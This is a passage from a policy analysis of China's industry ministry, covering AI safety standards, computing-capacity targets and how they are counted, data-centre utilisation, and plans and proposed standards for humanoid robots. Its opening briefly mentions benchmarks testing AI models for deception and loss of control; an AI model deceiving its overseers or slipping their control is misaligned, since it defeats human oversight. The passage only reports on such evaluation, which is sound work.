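The number of parts is weak evidence, though, because standards outside the safety part can also make AI safer. A shared method for testing large models can reveal dangerous faults as well as good performance. Standards can also turn vague duties into requirements an inspector can check, as the labelling standard does. A standard for measuring fairness or robustness could help ethics committees in the same way, by making it harder for a company to approve its own project based on a vague description.

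But the labelling standard came from the CAC, so it shows what standards can do, not how MIIT will use them. MIIT's record is more mixed. CAICT has included loss of control and deception in its benchmark, which a ministry interested only in adoption would not need to do. But a company that does badly on the tests faces no public embarrassment or penalty.

These gaps matter more if Chinese developers do little safety work of their own. Asia Society found that the country's leading labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Such a lab will probably test for little beyond what the standards cover, so it may not look for signs of deception or loss of control until a standard requires it.

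## Policies for computing infrastructure and humanoid robots

MIIT's policy plans for an industry usually set a target, give local governments and companies tasks, and end with a count of the results. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) is a typical example. The ministry and seven other bodies published it in January 2026, with these goals for 2027:

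- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use across manufacturing;
- 1,000 high-level AI agents for industry;
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets;
- 500 typical applications;
- 1,000 benchmark companies for others to copy.

The opinions encourage local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of computing capacity and AI models. They also call for large state-owned companies to try the technology first.

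Officials have a lot of discretion in measuring progress toward these targets because they decide which agents are "high-level" and which applications are "typical". A better sign of adoption is the share of manufacturers that use AI. The ministry's chief engineer put it at over 30% of larger firms in July 2026, according to the Xinhua report *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026). But this figure doesn't show how much those firms use AI, or whether they would have adopted it without the plan.

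### The 2023 computing plan

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which five other bodies also signed, called for more than 300 EFLOPS of computing capacity by 2025, with 35% of it, or more than 105 EFLOPS, for AI. One EFLOPS is 10^18 floating-point operations per second, or roughly what 500,000 ordinary server processors can do, by the plan's estimate.

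| Target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity (EFLOPS) | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| Share for AI | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| AI capacity this implies (EFLOPS) | 55 | 78 | 105 |
| AI computing centres | 30 | 40 | 50 |

Whether China met the target depends on the counting method. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书(2023 年)* (2023), a white paper on computing capacity, gave two totals for 2022, 180 EFLOPS for data centres and 302 EFLOPS based on the servers sold over six years. By the second method, China had already reached the 2025 target when the ministry set it. The plan evidently uses something like the first method, since MIIT had put national capacity at 197 EFLOPS in August 2023, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023).

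Numerical precision matters even more. Computers can store a number in 32 bits (FP32) or, less precisely, in 16 (FP16). AI models mostly tolerate the lower precision, and the same AI chip has a much higher measured speed at FP16. The 2023 plan doesn't specify a precision. Shenzhen's local version counted general computing at FP32 (Shenzhen government, *City sets target to take lead in computing power*, 2023), while officials now report AI capacity at FP16.

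At the end of 2025 China had 1,590 EFLOPS of AI capacity at FP16, according to the National Data Administration. That is 15 times the implied target of 105 EFLOPS, but the comparison may be very misleading if the target was in FP32. Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip of the period, is rated for 16 times as many operations at FP16 as at standard FP32. If all of China's AI chips had the same ratio, 1,590 EFLOPS at FP16 would equal about 99 at FP32, just short of the target. The real mix of chips is different, so this is only an illustration. Depending on the precision used for the target, China may have beaten it many times over or only roughly met it.

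China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026 and 2,592 at the end of September, up 146% in a year, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026). MIIT's plan for the communications industry sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, which requires growth of about 44% a year from the 2025 level. At the recent pace, China would reach the target in early 2028, so it looks easy to meet unless chips or electricity run short.

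### Faster connections

The 2023 plan also covered networks and storage, and called for delays of no more than one millisecond between important computing facilities in the same city. In June 2026, MIIT issued a three-year plan for AI and communications. Xinhua's *China issues three-year plan to boost AI integration with information, communications sector* (2026) reported that the plan aims to give at least 75% of metropolitan areas access to computing capacity within one millisecond by 2028. The plan sets out 17 tasks and calls for more than 30 high-value uses of AI. For 2030 it has only broad goals, such as breakthroughs in core technologies.

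Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the target concerns computing centres in or near a city. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, expects the target to help with self-driving cars, remote healthcare and factories, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026).

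The delay in the plan would make little difference to a chatbot. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026), a report on the AI industry, measured how long 11 Chinese platforms took to begin an answer with DeepSeek-R1. The average in September 2025 was 1.02 seconds, about a thousand times the delay in the plan.

### Who runs the national computing network

MIIT shares responsibility for computing policy with the NDRC, which led the "East Data, West Computing" project. The project sends computing work from the crowded eastern cities to western regions with cheaper land and power. It began in February 2022 with eight national computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters, Global Times reported. The National Data Administration, which the government set up under the NDRC in 2023, now does much of the coordination.

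The NDRC did not sign MIIT's 2023 plan, but the plan is based on the existing hubs and covers the fibre routes, technical standards and monitoring that connect them. Xie Cun, head of MIIT's Information and Communication Management Bureau, said in July 2026 that China had built more than 70 large data routes around the hubs in two years, as Zhou and Tang reported. Broadly, the NDRC decides where China concentrates its data centres, while MIIT connects them and licenses the companies that rent out their capacity.

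### Is the capacity in use?

A capacity target rewards officials for building computing capacity, whether or not anyone needs it. In 2025, the press reported that some new AI data centres, many of them backed by local governments, were largely unused. MIIT had recognized this risk in its 2023 action plan, where it told officials to examine proposed projects more carefully in areas where servers filled less than half of the existing racks.

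The closest thing to an official reply came at the July 2026 press conference, where officials said that 71.4% of the country's racks were full, according to Zhou and Tang. That is well above the 50% threshold, and some empty space is normal because new data centres take time to fill. But the figure is a national average, so some regions could still be half empty. It also measures only whether racks contain servers, so a rack full of chips with no customers counts as full.

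Idle capacity can also exist alongside a shortage. In January 2026, CAICT described computing resources as increasingly tight and expected use of large models on China's public clouds to have grown more than sixteenfold in 2025. Training a large model takes thousands of modern chips in one place, so small centres with older chips are of little use for it. Wang told Global Times that large models had exposed "structural imbalances" in China's computing resources and that a connected network could ease them.

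MIIT has responded by trying to match supply with demand. Xie promised closer monitoring, standards for pricing and evaluating computing services, and cheaper access for small companies. The ministry also calls for higher utilisation in its plan to 2030. But only one of the plan's 13 main indicators measures AI capacity, and none measures how much of it is in use. Local officials who want to look successful therefore still have more reason to build capacity than to find customers for it.

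The instruction on half-empty areas also shows how a plan can affect a company without binding it. A developer can legally propose a data centre in such an area, but officials have been told to be sceptical, and the developer needs their approval for things like land and power.

### The plan for humanoid robots

MIIT's guiding opinions of November 2023 present humanoid robots as a possible successor to computers, smartphones and electric cars. They divide the technology into three main parts:

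- The "brain" is the AI that perceives the surroundings, deals with people and decides what to do.
- The "cerebellum" is the software that controls movement and keeps the robot balanced.
- The "limbs" are the arms, hands and legs. The opinions treat the rest of the body, such as the skeleton and power supply, as related hardware.

If someone asks a robot for a cup, the brain finds the cup and plans how to fetch it, the cerebellum keeps the robot balanced as it walks over, and the hand grips the cup. The parts also work at different speeds. In Helix, a model from the American company Figure AI, the reasoning system runs seven to nine times a second and the movement system 200 times, according to CAICT.

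The opinions' goals for 2025 were breakthroughs in all three parts, a secure supply of core components and "batch production" of complete robots. They also set a goal of developing two or three companies with global influence and two or three industrial clusters. The goal for 2027 was for the industry to have a reliable supply chain, produce at scale and be an important source of economic growth.

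MIIT pursued these goals partly through an open competition. Under its August 2023 notice, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业*, the ministry published a list of technical problems and shortlisted up to five entrants for each. Shortlisted entrants had up to two years to solve their problem. An outside body then tested the results, and the ministry could name up to three winners.

### Robots built and robots at work

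The opinions gave no minimum batch size, so the 2025 production goal was easy to meet. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide that year, including over 5,000 from the Shanghai company Agibot. Agibot's production reached 15,000 in June 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

CAICT said in January 2026 that humanoid robots were at an early stage and were mainly used in teaching and research, shows and reception areas. It has little reason to understate the industry's progress, since its ministry promotes the industry. China had 30 training grounds for robots by the end of 2025. At one car factory, repeated training made UBTech's robots about 25% more efficient at moving goods than they had been before, but this figure doesn't show how they compare with human workers. CAICT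 also noted that robots often fail at tasks outside their training data, and that the industry thinks it needs at least a million hours of real-world data.

In June 2026, MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the companies owned by the central government, launched a campaign to train robots in real workplaces. It covers ten provinces and cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, along with central state-owned companies, China Electronics News (2026) reported. Each province must find at least 20 uses for the robots and each company at least ten, according to Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026).

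According to the Chinese summary, MIIT and SASAC aim to help create the ability to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 units. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) describes the target as putting more than 10,000 humanoid robots to commercial use, which is harder to claim than the ability to deploy them. The ministry's reporting form also has boxes for wheeled humanoids, four-legged robots and other types, so a final count may include machines that few people would call humanoid.

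The form's sample entry is more demanding. It describes a robot that plugs high-voltage test connectors into battery packs, a job that exposes workers to electrical sparks. The robot must place each connector to within half a millimetre, finish in 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. The sample user would deploy ten such robots by November 2026. Ten robots that meet this standard would be better evidence of progress than hundreds that greet visitors, but the hundreds would add more to the headline number.

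### Too many similar companies

In November 2025 the NDRC said that China had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots and warned that similar products could flood the market and squeeze out research. Under the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, officials are to guide companies away from "rat race" competition, in which many firms pursue the same business.

Local subsidies have the opposite effect. Shanghai's Minhang district, for example, offers robotics firms up to 30% of their research spending on core components, capped at 30 million yuan (about $4 million), and up to 5 million yuan a year towards computing costs. This makes sense for one district that wants a robot industry, but if dozens of districts do the same, they can keep many companies with similar products in business.

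Some duplication may be worth paying for, since nobody yet knows which designs will work, and competition can bring prices down quickly. The June campaign is meant to limit the waste by having companies share training sites and data, according to China Electronics News. But neither MIIT nor the NDRC has used these plans to cap the number of robot makers, and a company with a generous local backer has little reason to leave the market because of a warning alone.

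### From voluntary to mandatory standards

Standards give the ministry more control over the industry. MIIT has a separate committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body). In November 2026 the ministry issued five of the committee's industry standards, on grading intelligence, key components and training, according to Cnfol's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). A month earlier, the State Administration for Market Regulation had announced the first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect in 2027.

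MIIT's draft plan for the wider standards system, from August 2026, covers capability grades, factory work, ethics and a unique identifier for each robot. It also sets a target of more than 200 companies promoting and applying the standards by 2028. The committee has already led work on a platform that can give each robot an identity and track it from development to recycling, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

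The biggest change may come from MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice dated 2 December. It proposes work on nine mandatory national standards, including standards for the electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design of humanoid robots. The public has until 9 December to comment. These are proposals to start writing standards, so none is binding yet.

The ethics standard would be unusually specific. As MIIT describes it, a robot would have to:

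- keep reminding people that it is a robot while it is switched on;
- get the user's active consent before intimate physical contact;
- have a single control that turns off its emotional mode;
- avoid encouraging emotional dependence;
- protect privacy automatically in private settings and encrypt biometric data;
- carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

Companies would also have to destroy the data on scrapped robots so that nobody could recover it.

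### What a robot maker must obey

A private company in Shanghai might make one humanoid robot for factories and another that keeps elderly people company at home. It can legally ignore the 2023 opinions and the 2026 campaign, though a young company may badly need the subsidies and introductions to customers. If it accepts a grant, it has to meet the grant's conditions.

State-owned customers have less freedom, because managers of central state-owned companies answer to SASAC and so have good reason to meet the quota of ten uses. The quota could help the robot maker find buyers, but some may want a robot mainly so they can report that they have met it.

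A factory that buys the robots may write the voluntary standards into its contract. General laws on product quality and personal data apply regardless of the plans. The home robot may also fall under the rule on companion services, and a highly autonomous robot in a dangerous workplace may need an expert ethics review. If a robot has its own mobile connection, the company may need MIIT's permission to connect it to the telecommunications network.

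The proposed mandatory standards would go further, because the company could not sell a robot that failed them. It might have to redesign the home robot's conversation, add the emotional off switch and change how the robot stores recordings. The factory robot would probably need fewer changes under the ethics standard, but it would still have to meet the electrical and mechanical requirements. Until the standards take effect, the company can use the proposals to plan its next model.
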